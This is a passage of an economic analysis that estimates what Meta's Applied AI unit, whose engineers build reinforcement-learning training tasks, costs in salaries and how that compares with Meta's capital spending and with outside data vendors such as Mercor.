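Meta has not published a budget for Applied AI, so the figures here are estimates based on an assumed cost of $300,000 to $500,000 per person per year, including company shares. The midpoint, $400,000, is close to what the startup Mechanize pays engineers for similar work.

The severance Meta paid in May offers a check on this assumption. Meta recorded $1.2 billion in severance costs for about 8,000 people, or $150,000 each. An American with five years at the company received 26 weeks of base pay. If that was typical, average base pay was somewhat below $300,000, because the $150,000 also covered health insurance. Engineers receive shares on top of base pay, so a total of $400,000 seems reasonable, although the people Meta laid off were not all engineers or Americans.

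The number of people is just as uncertain, because the unit had about 6,500 in June and an unknown number have left since. The lower figure in the table, 3,000, is the number of engineers who were making reinforcement-learning tasks full-time in July, according to SemiAnalysis.

| People in the unit | Yearly cost at $300,000 each | At $400,000 | At $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $0.9 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
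| 6,500 | $1.95 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.25 billion |

The cost so far is lower because the unit has not existed for a full year. This estimate assumes that the unit averaged 1,500 people from the second week of April to May 20 and 6,500 from then until the end of June. If it stayed at 6,500, its staff had worked about 3,700 person-years by early December, or about 2,200 if it fell to 3,000 at the start of July. The cost to date would be between $660 million and $1.85 billion, not counting the computing power and AI tokens the engineers used.

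These sums are small compared with Meta's spending on infrastructure. In October the company raised the lower end of its 2026 capital spending forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the upper end at $145 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). A full year of Applied AI would cost between 0.6% and 2.4% of the forecast amount. Meta's capital spending in the third quarter was $34.9 billion, or about $380 million a day. At its June size and $400,000 per person, the unit would cost about as much in a year as Meta spent on infrastructure in a week.

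Zuckerberg was prepared to take much larger risks than spending a few billion dollars on better training data, which would pay off if it made Meta's chips even slightly more useful. In Cheeky Pint's episode *Muse Wonder* (2026), he recalls asking Wang, "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?" at the end of 2025, when Meta was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the new models.

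But salaries don't fully measure what Meta gave up to staff the unit. The company would have employed many of these engineers anyway, so much of what it gave up is the work they would have done on Instagram, infrastructure or security. That work could be worth much more than their pay if their absence made a serious failure more likely, or much less if their old teams really did have too many people.

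At the low end, leading developers pay outside vendors $5,000 per coding task. To match that price, an engineer who costs $400,000 a year would have to produce 80 good tasks, or about 1.7 a week over 46 working weeks. Some of Applied AI's engineers had a quota of two a week, which works out at about $4,350 per task if every task is good enough to use and $8,700 if only half are. So the unit could be slightly cheaper than a vendor or considerably more expensive, depending on how many of its tasks MSL rejects.

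At $400,000 a year and 40 hours a week, a Meta engineer costs about $217 an hour, roughly twice the average for experts from the data company Mercor. An hour of the engineer's work would have to be worth roughly twice as much to justify the difference, which is plausible for the hardest problems in large software systems but much less so for routine grading.

Vendors might not have been able to supply enough experts, so price may not have been the deciding factor. At their average rate, the hours that Mercor's experts worked in the second quarter of 2026 were worth a little over $250 million, or about $1 billion a year. To spend $2.6 billion a year on such experts, Meta would have needed more than twice as many as Mercor was supplying to all its customers. Meta already employed thousands of engineers and could reassign them within weeks.
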